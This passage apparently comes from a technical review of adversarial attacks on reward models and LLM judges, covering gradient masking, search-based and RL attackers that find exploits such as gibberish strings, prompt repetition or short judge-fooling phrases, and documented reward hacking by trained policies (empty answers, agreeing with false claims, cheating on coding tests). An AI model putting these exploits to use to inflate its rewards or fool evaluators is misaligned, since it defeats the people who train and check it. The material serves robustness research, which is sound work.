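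*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two process reward models that differ only in how they were trained. One learned from human labels of correct and incorrect steps, and the other learned without labels, from a language model's own probabilities that each step is right. When used to choose the best of eight answers, they reached average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1% over three benchmarks.

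The two reward models behaved quite differently in reinforcement learning. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the labelled reward model led to empty or nearly empty answers around iteration 30. With the unlabelled one, the collapse came around iteration 100 and was milder. The policy wrote one sensible first step and stopped. For example, it set up the two cases of an absolute-value equation and solved neither. Under the minimum rule, stopping after a correct first step is rewarded as highly as stopping after an empty sentence.

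The outcome also depended on the policy. Gadetsky and colleagues trained two mathematics-tuned policies on the unlabelled reward model and saw no sign of reward hacking by the end of training. Both policies collapsed when trained on the labelled reward model, the 7-billion-parameter one within 50 iterations and the 1.5-billion-parameter one after several hundred.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), policies trained only on process rewards collapsed within 30 to 40 steps with each of three other reward models, including the one that Cheng and colleagues built. Their accuracy started at about 53%, much higher than on the AIME problems, and fell to 2.2% with one reward model and 0.0% with the other two.

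Training with the Qwen reward model doesn't always ruin a policy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes GRPO training that used it only on problems where a separate check of the final answer marked every sampled answer wrong. The trained policy averaged 63.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, which was not substantially better than GRPO without process rewards. Under this scheme, an empty sentence could still score well on the hardest problems, but it would earn nothing on a problem that another sampled answer had solved.

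None of these studies attacked its reward models with gradients. They confirm that reinforcement learning often finds the flaw of rewarding almost empty answers, but they can't show whether a gradient attack would miss it.

### Experiments that would settle the question

Skywork-7B's scores under the gradient attack were modest, like the Qwen model's, and adding a single optimised token lowered its score from 0.287 to 0.222. Tiwari and colleagues didn't train a policy against it, so its partial robustness could disappear under reinforcement learning, as the Qwen model's did. The simplest addition to the study would be to train a policy against it using GRPO, with the same settings as for the other two models.

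Every possible one-token attack on the Qwen model can be tested. The model's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so scoring every insertion on all eight solutions takes about 1.2 million evaluations and no gradients. If the best token scores no higher than the optimiser's 0.355, the gradient attack did as well as possible at that length. If the best token scores much higher, the gradient attack missed it, and rerunning the attack with other settings would show whether tuning could have found that token.

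The experimenters can't test every sequence of 50 or 100 tokens, but two comparisons would still help. They could start a gradient attack and an edit search from the same bland paragraph, give each the same computing time, and compare the final scores. They could also train a policy with GRPO to write only the inserted text while the flawed solution stays fixed. Reinforcement learning and the gradient attack would then search the same set of texts, so a difference in what they search could no longer explain a gap between their results.

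The most informative test would use the exploit that GRPO has already found. The experimenters could let the gradient attack write the whole answer, starting from unrelated text and using about as many tokens as the opening sentence. A sequence of that length is known to score 1.0, so a failed attack wouldn't mean that no exploit exists. If the attack stalls at a low score, they could restart it from copies of the sentence with one or two words replaced. If it still fails across several random seeds and optimiser settings, that would be strong evidence of masking. If it succeeds from unrelated text, that would mean that the gradients can lead to the exploit and that the original attack missed it because it had to keep the flawed solution.

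## Language reward models attacked with and without gradients

In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the gradient attack and GRPO differed both in what they could change and in how they searched. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) removed much of that difference in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They attacked one language reward model with three methods, one of which used gradients. The methods shared the same starting texts, search procedure and budget, and differed only in how they proposed edits.

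### Three ways to propose an edit

Tamber and colleagues turned a 3-billion-parameter language model into a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives one preferred and three rejected responses for each prompt. They excluded every prompt on which any of their models already scored a rejected response above the preferred one, drew 100 of the rest, and attacked all three rejected responses to each. An attack succeeded if the edited response outscored the preferred one.

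The search keeps up to 16 versions of a response at a time. At each step it makes 16 edited copies of each version, scores all 256 with the reward model and keeps the best. It gives up after 512 steps, by which time it has scored about 131,000 texts.

Random string edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps, known as HotFlip, use the slope of the score at each token's embedding to predict which replacement would raise the score most. Language-model swaps use ModernBERT, a separate model trained to guess hidden words, to suggest plausible replacements for a word.

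Against the original reward model, gradient-guided swaps needed 93.8 edits on average and language-model swaps needed 48.6. These averages count every failed attack as 512 edits, so they reflect both an attack's speed and its success rate. Without the failures, the averages are about 73 edits for gradient-guided swaps, 68 for random string edits and 45 for language-model swaps.

Tamber and colleagues then retrained the reward model in several ways. To train against an attack, they made one edited copy of each response and penalised the reward model whenever the copy scored higher than the original. The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the average number of edits in brackets.

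| Training of the reward model | Random string edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Against gradient-guided swaps, medium | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Against gradient-guided swaps, strong | 30.3% (403) | 42.0% (382) | 89.7% (140) |
| Against random string edits, medium | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
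| Against random string edits, strong | 29.7% (408) | 70.0% (281) | 95.0% (106) |
| One-step PGD on the embeddings, medium | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |

Medium training against gradient-guided swaps cut their success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%, but language-model swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. A developer who had tested only with gradients would have overestimated the improvement. Average accuracy on two standard benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it barely changed, from 63.3% to 63.2%.

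### Whether the training masked the gradients

These results resemble gradient masking in two ways. An attack without access to the model's internals beat one with access, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign. The training also recreated the incentive that Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers, because it used the reward model's own gradient to choose each swap.

However, much of the improvement was real. Random string edits don't use gradients, so masking can't make them harder, yet the average number needed rose from 97.9 to 226. After strong training, they succeeded 30.3% of the time, compared with 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps.

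Medium training hindered gradient-guided swaps most, raising their average number of edits 2.8-fold, compared with 2.3-fold for random string edits and 1.6-fold for language-model swaps. Masking would produce this order, but so would a model learning to recognise the edits it trained on. Training against random string edits gives a model no reason to distort its gradients, yet it produced a similar pattern, with increases of 2.6-fold for random string edits, 1.9-fold for gradient-guided swaps and 1.5-fold for language-model swaps. Each training method protected best against its own edits, and both protected least against language-model swaps.

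A likely reason is that random string edits and gradient-guided swaps both leave garbled text, while language-model swaps leave text that Tamber and colleagues describe as much more readable. A reward model that learns to give garbled text low scores will resist the first two attacks but remain vulnerable to fluent edits. This would also explain why gradients helped more against other kinds of scorer. Gradient-guided swaps needed 16 edits against retrievers, which find passages that match a search query, and 62 against rerankers, which sort those passages. Language-model swaps needed 34 and 88. A few garbled but relevant words may be enough to make a passage look relevant, whereas a reward model's score probably also depends on how well a response reads. Tamber and colleagues don't test this explanation.

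A similar gap appears in Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, never trained adversarially. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 68.3% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter version, while language-model swaps succeeded 89.7% of the time. So the gap alone can't show that training against gradients taught a model to mask them, though ordinary training can sometimes leave useless gradients too, as it did in the ballot-reading networks.

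Some successful language-model swaps may not be exploits. The test checks only whether the edited response outscores the preferred one, and nobody rejudges the edited text. In one published example, the rejected response helps with a harmful request, and the swaps change its ending into a rough warning that such content is illegal. The edited response is clumsy but arguably better than the original, so a higher score is partly deserved.

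The last row of the table tests training with one-step PGD, which starts from a random point close to the token embeddings. The same recipe once led image classifiers to mask their gradients. Masking should hurt the gradient-guided attack most, but the average for that attack rose least, by 31%, compared with 35% for language-model swaps and 51% for random string edits. This is mild evidence against masking. The training perturbations were tiny, at most about 0.0005 in length, and a token swap moves much further. Tamber and colleagues also didn't attack the embeddings with many gradient steps, which is how researchers found the masking in image classifiers trained with one step.

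In this attack, the gradient only proposes candidate token swaps, and the reward model then scores each one. If the gradient became useless, the attack would turn into a search over arbitrary swaps and could still succeed, so masking would make the attack slower. To detect masking, the experimenters would need to run the same search with randomly proposed tokens. If gradient-guided swaps beat random ones before training but not after it, the gradient no longer helps the search. Random string edits are a poor substitute for random token swaps, because they also change characters and word order. Tamber and colleagues' data therefore don't show masking, though they can't exclude it.

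Their data show more clearly that a small budget can mislead. They attacked a retriever with random string edits, before and after strong training against those edits. A search that scored up to 8,192 texts succeeded 72% of the time before training and 9% afterwards. With 16 times that budget, it succeeded 99.7% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. The search used no gradients, so the apparent robustness came from stopping it too early.

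### Text attacks that failed and a trained attacker that succeeded

Attacks that don't use gradients can also give false reassurance. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried two existing text attacks on reward models. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and StyleAdv rewrites a response in another style, such as Biblical prose. Neither uses the reward model's gradients, so gradient masking can't explain why they failed.

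For a controlled test, Bukharin and colleagues used a strong 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained a smaller reward model on its preferences. An attack succeeded if the smaller model scored the attacking response above an ordinary one and the larger model scored it below. On test prompts, TextFooler succeeded 18.8% of the time and StyleAdv never did. Under a stricter test, which required the larger model to score the response far below ordinary ones, TextFooler never succeeded either.

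They attribute these failures to the design of the attacks. Both attacks were designed for weaker text classifiers such as BERT, not for models that learn from pairs of responses. The attacks also change the meaning of a response so little that the two reward models rarely disagree about it. Swapping in a synonym seldom makes a good answer bad, so even if the swap raised the score, it would often not be an exploit.

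Ordinary reinforcement learning did little better. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the smaller reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Of its responses, 7.6% met the looser test and 1.3% met the stricter one. Many were still good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A developer who stopped there would have had some reason to trust the reward model.

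Their own attacker, Adv-RM, succeeded on every test prompt under both definitions. It is also a language model trained by reinforcement learning, using only scores, but it pursues a different goal. Let R₁ be the reward model under attack and R₂ a second reward model. If a response scores above the usual level on R₁, the attacker's reward is

R₁ − λ · R₂,

where λ was 8, 10 or 12. Responses that score lower on R₁ earn less than any response that passes. Suppose λ is 10 and the scores are scaled so that an ordinary response gets 0. A response that gets 1 from both models earns the attacker −9, and one that gets 1 from R₁ and −1 from R₂ earns 11. The attacker therefore has a strong reason to look for responses that only R₁ likes.

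The choice of goal mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two reward models equal weight, success on the stricter test fell from 92.9% to 16.4% on the training prompts. When they no longer required a high score from R₁, success fell to zero. A reinforcement-learning attack may therefore find nothing because it had the wrong goal, even if the reward model has many exploits.

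They also attacked three publicly available reward models. Four people who didn't know which method had produced each response judged 50 samples per method. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

| Reward model | TextFooler | Long ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

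The size of the gap depended on the judge. When the language model Llama 405B replaced human judges, Adv-RM's success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model was only 24%. TextFooler's success rate against the Skywork model was 56% with the language model DeepSeek-R1 as judge, but 2% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the exploits may fool language-model judges too. Adv-RM beat the other methods under every judge, but any single rate is uncertain.

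Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. These exploits hardly transferred between models, so an attack found on one would have been a poor test of the others.

### Gibberish that random sampling did not find

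Adv-RM's attacker starts as an ordinary language model, so it mostly explores text that such a model would write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) widened the search with a method called TOMPA. The attacker writes a response in normal language, a fixed mapping replaces each token with another from the reward model's vocabulary, and the reward model scores the result, which is meaningless to a reader. GRPO then trains the attacker on that score. TOMPA never uses the reward model's gradients or internal values, and it doesn't penalize the attacker for drifting from normal language.

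The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts with eight responses per prompt. One version of the attack used a random reordering of the vocabulary as the mapping. In the other, the attacker and the reward model had different vocabularies, and the reward model interpreted the attacker's token numbers using its own vocabulary.

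| Responses | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attacker with the two vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Attacker with the reordered vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

None of the 800 random strings beat GPT-5's answer, so a developer who tested the reward model with random tokens would have found no exploit. There are more than 10^10,000 possible strings of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so 800 draws can show only that winning strings are rare. Uniform random text also lacks the head start that the policy has in the padded-answer example.

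Before training, the attacker with the reordered vocabulary averaged −18.15, worse than random tokens. But 1.1% of its responses (nine out of 800) already beat GPT-5's answers. Its scores must have varied widely, which gave GRPO something to learn from. If those successes were spread evenly over the prompts, best-of-100 selection from the untrained attacker would have found one about two-thirds of the time. A low average score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a search can succeed from that starting point.

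The attack also worked on a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, where its two versions averaged +16.86 and +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5's answers. Random tokens averaged −7.94 and beat GPT-5 in 1% of cases. Those eight successes out of 800 could all come from a single prompt on which GPT-5's answer scored badly, so they aren't good evidence that random sampling finds exploits in this model.

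The high scores also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses of the attacker with two vocabularies at 256-token intervals and scored each truncated version. The average score was about +7 at 1,792 tokens and above +30 at the full 2,048. An attack limited to 100 tokens, like the one on the process reward models, could have missed this exploit even with perfect gradients. The jump suggests a steep reward surface, but the measurements are too widely spaced to show how steep it is between neighbouring texts.

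Zhang and colleagues didn't run a gradient attack, so their results can't show that gradients would have failed. But Tamber and colleagues had attacked the same reward model. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 88.0% of the time, language-model swaps 93.7% and random string edits 84.0%. Gradient-guided swaps were probably somewhat better than random edits, since they also needed fewer edits on average (166 compared with 215). However, the two studies used different tests of success, and a rejected response needs a much smaller score increase to beat a preferred one than gibberish needs to reach +43.78. Nobody has reported whether a gradient search can reach that score on this model.

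TOMPA's mapping also shows how much reinforcement learning depends on what its policy can produce. An ordinary policy would almost never write these strings, so it could train against the Skywork model for a long time without finding them. Zhang and colleagues changed which strings the attacker searched but kept a standard algorithm and learning rate, and the attacker then beat GPT-5's answer on every prompt.

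### Exploits that a policy would write

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, object that gradient attacks find strings a policy would never write, which may not matter to a developer who only wants to train a policy. They study judges, which are language models that read a question, a response and a reference answer and reply "Yes" or "No", which serves as the reward. They measure how natural a string is by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely choices a language model has at each token. Strings from gradient-based attacks have a perplexity between a million and a hundred million, while those from their own search are between 1 and 100.

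Their search uses no gradients. It uses the judge's own predictions of which tokens are likely to come next in a solution, extends the most likely candidates to at most seven tokens, and keeps those that turn a correct "No" into a "Yes". When such a string replaced the whole response, at least one string in the collection fooled the judge on over 90% of the wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Adding the strings to a wrong solution worked less often, with average success rates of 58.1% for one judge, 27.5% for another and at most 23% for the other general-purpose judges.

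*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes scoring every possible one-token response to a few simple questions, then using a gradient-guided search for responses of two and three tokens. Many of the highest-scoring sequences were ungrammatical. A gradient-guided search can therefore find high-scoring text that a policy would produce only after drifting far from normal language.

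This weakens the case that gradient attacks predict which exploits training will find, but it doesn't make their failures reassuring. One judge that Li and colleagues tested, general-verifier, seemed almost impossible to fool. Strings found on other models fooled it less than 4% of the time on each dataset. But a different set of strings, which imitated the formatting of a conversation, reached a 32% success rate on one of those datasets, and Li and colleagues report that reward hacking persisted when general-verifier supplied the reward. They conclude that the rate below 4% measures only how well attacks transfer from other models.

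In their reinforcement-learning runs, whether a policy learned to fool the judge also depended on the random seed. They trained policies with GRPO against a 30-billion-parameter judge, using ten seeds for each dataset. Five of the ten runs on the MATH dataset collapsed into fooling the judge, as did three of the ten on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A developer who ran a single seed would have seen no collapse half the time on MATH and 70% of the time on GSM8K. With three seeds, the chance of seeing none would still be about 13% on MATH and 34% on GSM8K.

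### Retraining on the exploits an attacker finds

Developers can add the exploits they find to the reward model's training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter judge on the strings they had found, and none of the 20 later GRPO runs collapsed. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary response preferred over an attacker's response. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it again and repeated the process. After two rounds their attack no longer succeeded, and policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

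Training on exploits found from scores alone should be less likely to cause gradient masking than Tamber and colleagues' training against gradient-guided swaps. The search for these exploits doesn't use the reward model's gradient, so distorting that gradient wouldn't lower the training loss. Tramèr and colleagues relied on the same principle with image classifiers. For reward models, this is still an inference, because none of these studies compared the gradients of models trained in the two ways.

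A new reward model can still learn only the flaws that its attacker finds. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses exploits that work on both of its reward models, since the attacker gets no reward for a response that both models score highly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured this weakness while testing their own method. They trained policies with PPO and recorded how often the policies agreed with a user's false claims and how often they cheated on programming tests instead of solving the problem. The table gives results for policies built on Llama-3.1-8B.

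| Training | Agreed with false claims | Cheated on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| PPO on the original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| PPO after Adv-RM retraining | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| PPO after retraining on Beigi's attacker | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| PPO with Beigi's auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM's retraining helped, but the policy still cheated on tests nearly ten times as often as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases in the training data that both of Adv-RM's reward models share. In their own method, an attacker trains against a single frozen reward model while a second network, the auditor, learns to recognise exploits from that reward model's internal values. The auditor then lowers the reward for suspicious responses during the policy's training. An independent test would be more convincing, because Beigi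 and colleagues were comparing Adv-RM with their own method, but Adv-RM's designers had predicted this weakness.

Training against several attacks at once also gave only modest gains. After Tamber and colleagues trained reward models against random string edits, gradient-guided swaps, one-step PGD and inserted sentences together, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 64.7% of the time and fluent language-model swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. The hardened reward models were nevertheless better training targets. Tamber and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 8-billion-parameter policies on the ordinary and the hardened reward models, and another language model compared the answers. The policies trained on the hardened models won about 46% of comparisons, lost 39% to 43% and tied the rest. They also tended to drift less from their starting point.

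## Testing whether a reward model's gradients are masked

Tamber and colleagues' results don't show whether their training masked the reward model's gradients, and a few extra runs would have reduced the uncertainty. An evaluator who suspects masking from the start can plan those runs. The eight checks below form one procedure for testing reward models. Researchers have used most of them separately, on classifiers or on reward models, and combining them is an inference from that work.

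### An invented example

In this invented example, a reward model grades worked solutions to school mathematics problems. It gives each step an unbounded logit, turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and returns the lowest step score. The developer takes 100 solutions, each with one wrong step, and uses a gradient attack to insert 20 tokens just before that step. An attacked solution counts as an exploit if it scores at least 0.9 and is still wrong. After 500 gradient steps per solution, none reaches 0.9, and the developer reports that the reward model resists exploitation.

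A failed attack could mean that the search set contains no exploit, that masked gradients kept the attack from finding one, that the attack was too weak, or that the set was too narrow.

### Checks on the gradient attack

A working attack should end with a higher score than it started with. The evaluator needs two baselines, the unaltered solutions and the same solutions with 20 neutral tokens inserted, because the insertion alone can lower the score. In the example, these average 0.06 and 0.05, and the attack ends at 0.09. Masking could explain this small gain, but so could a poor step size, code that returns the last text instead of the best one, or a search set with nothing better in it. The evaluator therefore repeats the attack with other step sizes and more steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. In the example's repeated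 attacks, the average never passes 0.11, which makes poor settings a less likely explanation.

The evaluator then removes the limits on the attack and checks whether the score approaches its maximum. An unlimited attack on a classifier should succeed 100% of the time. A reward model has no equivalent figure, but the score of any good answer is a lower bound on the maximum. Correct solutions to the same problems average 0.96, so an attack that may rewrite the whole solution should reach at least that. In the example it stops at 0.35, although the texts it could produce certainly include better ones, so the problem must be in the gradients or the optimiser.

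For text, the evaluator can also let the inserted positions hold any vector, not only the embeddings of real tokens. When Tiwari and colleagues did this with Skywork-1.5B, a single free vector raised the average score substantially. The best free vector scores at least as high as the best real token. If the search for a free vector also fails, the discreteness of text isn't the only obstacle.

A reward model's gradients may still be masked even if an unlimited attack reaches the maximum reward. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) identified six image classifiers as masking their gradients. Five of them had 0% accuracy under an unlimited attack, as an unmasked classifier would.

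Next, the evaluator compares the slopes with measured changes in the score. For each of 1,000 random token swaps, the evaluator records the change the slope predicts, then scores the new text to find the actual change. The evaluator also scores the points 1% and 10% of the way to the new embedding, to see how far the slope can be trusted. In the example, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes is 0.97 at 1% of the distance, 0.55 at 10% and 0.05 at the full distance. The gradient is correct but predicts changes in the score only very close to the original embedding, and no real token lies that close.

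If the predicted and actual score changes disagree even at 1% of the full distance, the cause may be a component without a usable derivative, a software error or rounding. In bfloat16, scores just below 1 can change only in jumps of about 0.004, so the evaluator should run this comparison in higher precision. Straight-line predictions are often poor for text, so the evaluator should also compare a low correlation at the full distance with the correlation for a similar reward model that gradient attacks do fool. In the example, that correlation is 0.40.

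### Attacks that bypass the original gradient

The sigmoid and the minimum can both weaken the gradient in the invented model. A wrong step with a logit of −6 scores 0.0025. From the slope there, raising the logit by 6 should add 0.015 to the score, but it adds 0.498. For the backward pass, the evaluator starts from the logits and replaces the minimum with a soft minimum. The forward pass still uses the original reward model. The evaluator then repeats the attack with the same insertions and 500 steps. Athalye and colleagues note that such a replacement can give a more useful gradient even if the network is already differentiable.

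Now 31 of the 100 solutions reach 0.9. Since only the backward pass has changed, this is the clearest sign of masking in the procedure. As a control, the evaluator replaces the restored gradient with random directions, and only two solutions reach 0.9, so the restored gradient is helping the attack. When the evaluator uses the logits but keeps the original minimum, four solutions reach 0.9, which suggests that the minimum caused most of the masking. If the restored attack had also failed, the reward model might still have had exploits, because the evaluator might have repaired the wrong component.

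A score-only edit search over the same 20-token insertions doesn't use a backward pass. With 50,000 scorings per solution, it brings 12 solutions to a score of 0.9. It also examines far more texts than the gradient attack, so the evaluator should compare the two at equal compute. If a gradient step takes as much compute as three scorings, the attack's 500 steps equal 1,500 scorings. With that many scorings, the edit search still brings three solutions to 0.9, while the original gradient attack brought none, which points to masking. The other explanation is that the edit search tries better kinds of edit, as Tamber's fluent word swaps did. Running one search twice, once with gradient-guided token proposals and once with random ones, distinguishes the two explanations.

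The evaluator can also attack a similar reward model and score the resulting texts with the original one. In the example, the second model has the same base network and training data but averages the step logits, and nine of the texts that exploit it reach 0.9 on the original. If a transferred attack works better than a direct one, the original model's gradients may be masked, though a badly tuned direct attack would produce the same pattern. Failure to transfer is little evidence against masking, since the exploits that Bukharin and colleagues found hardly transferred between reward models.

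Finally, the evaluator trains a policy by reinforcement learning without the penalty for drifting from its starting point, because that penalty can hide exploitation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained small policies to summarise Reddit posts and measured true quality with a larger "gold" reward model. With a penalty weight of 0.01, a policy trained with their corrected method won 60.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries, but with a weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both the corrected and the standard method. Under the standard method with a weight of 0.01, the gold reward rose at first and fell only after the policy had drifted a long way, so stopping early would also have hidden the problem.

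The evaluator needs two kinds of run, each with several random seeds. In the first, the policy writes only the 20 inserted tokens, so that it searches the same set as the gradient attack. In the example, it brings 26 solutions to 0.9. In the second, the policy writes the whole answer, and it learns to copy out the question and stop, scoring 0.99 on average. That answer lies outside the gradient attack's search set, so it shows that the set was too narrow but is not evidence about the gradients.

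### Judging the high scorers

A solution may deserve its high score, so raters who know neither the score nor the method should read every solution that reached 0.9, mixed with unaltered ones. They find that the inserted text corrects the wrong step in nine of the 31 solutions from the restored attack, which leaves 22 exploits.

The 22 exploits refute the developer's claim. They also show that the original attack failed because of its gradients, since it could have returned any of these exploits in the same number of steps. If only the longer runs had found exploits, the cause would have been too few steps.

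The judge should not be used to tune the attack or the training. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by the gold model's win rates, then reported win rates from the same gold model. This treats the methods equally but favours settings that happen to suit that judge. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs can't replace judging. Tamber and colleagues' most strongly hardened reward model had a worse held-out loss than the ordinary one, yet policies trained on it gave better answers.

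### Where the checks themselves fail

Researchers began to use the five warning signs from image classification as a complete test, though they were never meant as one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes to train networks with and without the noise, then attacked them with ten steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels.

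| Network | Ordinary attack | Gradient averaged over 25 noise draws |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 50.9% | – |
| Noise, one scale per layer | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise, one scale per channel | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| Noise, one scale per weight | 63.4% | 48.0% |

The noise seemed to add about ten points of robustness, but averaging the gradient showed that it had reduced robustness. A vision transformer had the same pattern with smaller differences. For the transformer, averaging revealed the loss of robustness only when the attack took ten steps. With one step, it still looked more robust with noise than without.

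Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report that the defence passed the checklist. Their own figures also don't show the first sign of masking, since ten attack steps beat one. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist and warn that even then "not all cases of obfuscated gradients may be perfectly covered". Averaging would change nothing for the invented reward model, which is deterministic, but a reward model with randomness in its scoring would need it.

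Gomes proposes measuring the degree of masking instead of giving a yes or no. He prefers two measures: the cosine similarity between the one-step perturbation and the PGD perturbation, a measure Tramèr and colleagues had also used, and how closely PGD's successive perturbations agree in direction. Both take much less computation than a strong attack. The table gives the first measure for some of his CIFAR-10 classifiers, along with their accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8 brightness levels.

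| Classifier | Similarity | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 0.72 | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| One-step training, limit of 16 levels | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 0.12 | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 67.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 73.5% | 39.0% |

The measure separates the classifier trained on one-step attacks from the one trained on PGD, but it gives the undefended classifier almost the same value as the one-step classifier. PGD fooled both the undefended and one-step classifiers on every image. A low similarity therefore shows that a single gradient step is a poor guide, but a longer gradient attack may still succeed.

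PGD overstated robustness most for two published defences, Feature Scatter (by 28.5 points) and Adversarial Interpolation (by 34.5 points), but their similarity was in the middle of the range. The measure uses PGD as its reference, so it can't detect cases where PGD fails. Gomes acknowledges that the values depend on the network's architecture and that the measures are based on intuition and experiment, not theory. The correlation over token swaps in the invented example has the same limits. A developer can use it to compare versions of one reward model, but no value proves that the gradients are sound.

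### Why one exploit outweighs many failed attacks

A single exploit disproves the claim that a search set contains none, but to prove the claim, the developer would have to check every output in the set. That is feasible for one-token insertions. With 20-token insertions and a vocabulary of 150,000, each solution has more than 10^103 possible insertions, which is too many to check.

Tests can likewise reveal masking but can't rule it out. If a gradient attack misses an exploit it could have returned, the attack has failed, and the controls can trace the failure to the gradients. But even many successful attacks don't show that the gradients lead to every exploit.

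Suppose the developer retrains the invented reward model on the 22 exploits, and all eight checks then find no problems. If the evaluator drew 20,000 random insertions from a language model and found no exploits, the share of exploits among such insertions is probably small. If the true share is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^20,000, which is below 5% when p exceeds about 3/20,000, or 0.015%.

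Exploits could matter in training even if they start as only 0.015% of outputs. If they score one point more than all other outputs and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best possible policy multiplies their odds by about 22,000, which would raise their share to about 77%.

Failed searches are also weaker evidence of resistance when the search budget is small, as Tamber's attacks on a hardened retriever showed. The evaluator should report the success rate at several budgets. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator has not yet measured the reward model's resistance.

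The evaluator can estimate the attack's power by planting exploits, as researchers did with a classifier when they tested the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence. For a reward model, the evaluator could fine-tune ten copies, each to give high scores to any solution containing a particular phrase, and count how many of the planted flaws the attack finds. For an evaluator who began 90% sure that the reward model has an exploit within reach, the table uses Bayes' rule to show how sure they should remain if the attack finds none.

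| Chance that the attack finds an existing exploit | Probability that one exists after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 99% | 8% |

If an attack finds only one in ten planted flaws, its failure to find an exploit is almost no evidence that the reward model has none. The measured detection rate is also only a rough estimate, since an attack that finds six of ten planted flaws could have a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Natural exploits may also be harder to find than planted ones.

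### Certified bounds

A mathematical guarantee could replace the open-ended search for exploits. A literature search through October 2026 found no certified upper limit on a language reward model's score that holds for every answer a policy might write. Several recent works prove or estimate something narrower.

*RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates reward models that attach a confidence interval to each score. The interval describes the uncertainty in the model's estimate, not the highest score an attacker could reach. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if a reward model's score is wrong by at most η, the combined reward in its training scheme shifts by at most η/2. But it assumes a value for η without establishing it. If an exploit scores 1 but deserves 0, η is 1 and the bound allows a shift of 0.5. More of the protection may come from the training scheme itself, which multiplies the score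 by a separate term called the uplift, so an error in the score has no effect when the uplift is zero.

Ono and colleagues certify something about the reward model's weights. Their method concerns whether a response scores above or below the average of its group, since this decides whether training makes it more or less likely. For a reward model whose last layer is linear, they prove that this sign can't change unless the layer's weights move by at least

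Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the response's score minus the group average, h is the vector of features that the last layer receives, and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. With A = 0.5 and a feature distance of 10, the radius is 0.05. Training then gives less weight to responses with a small radius, or even reverses their effect.

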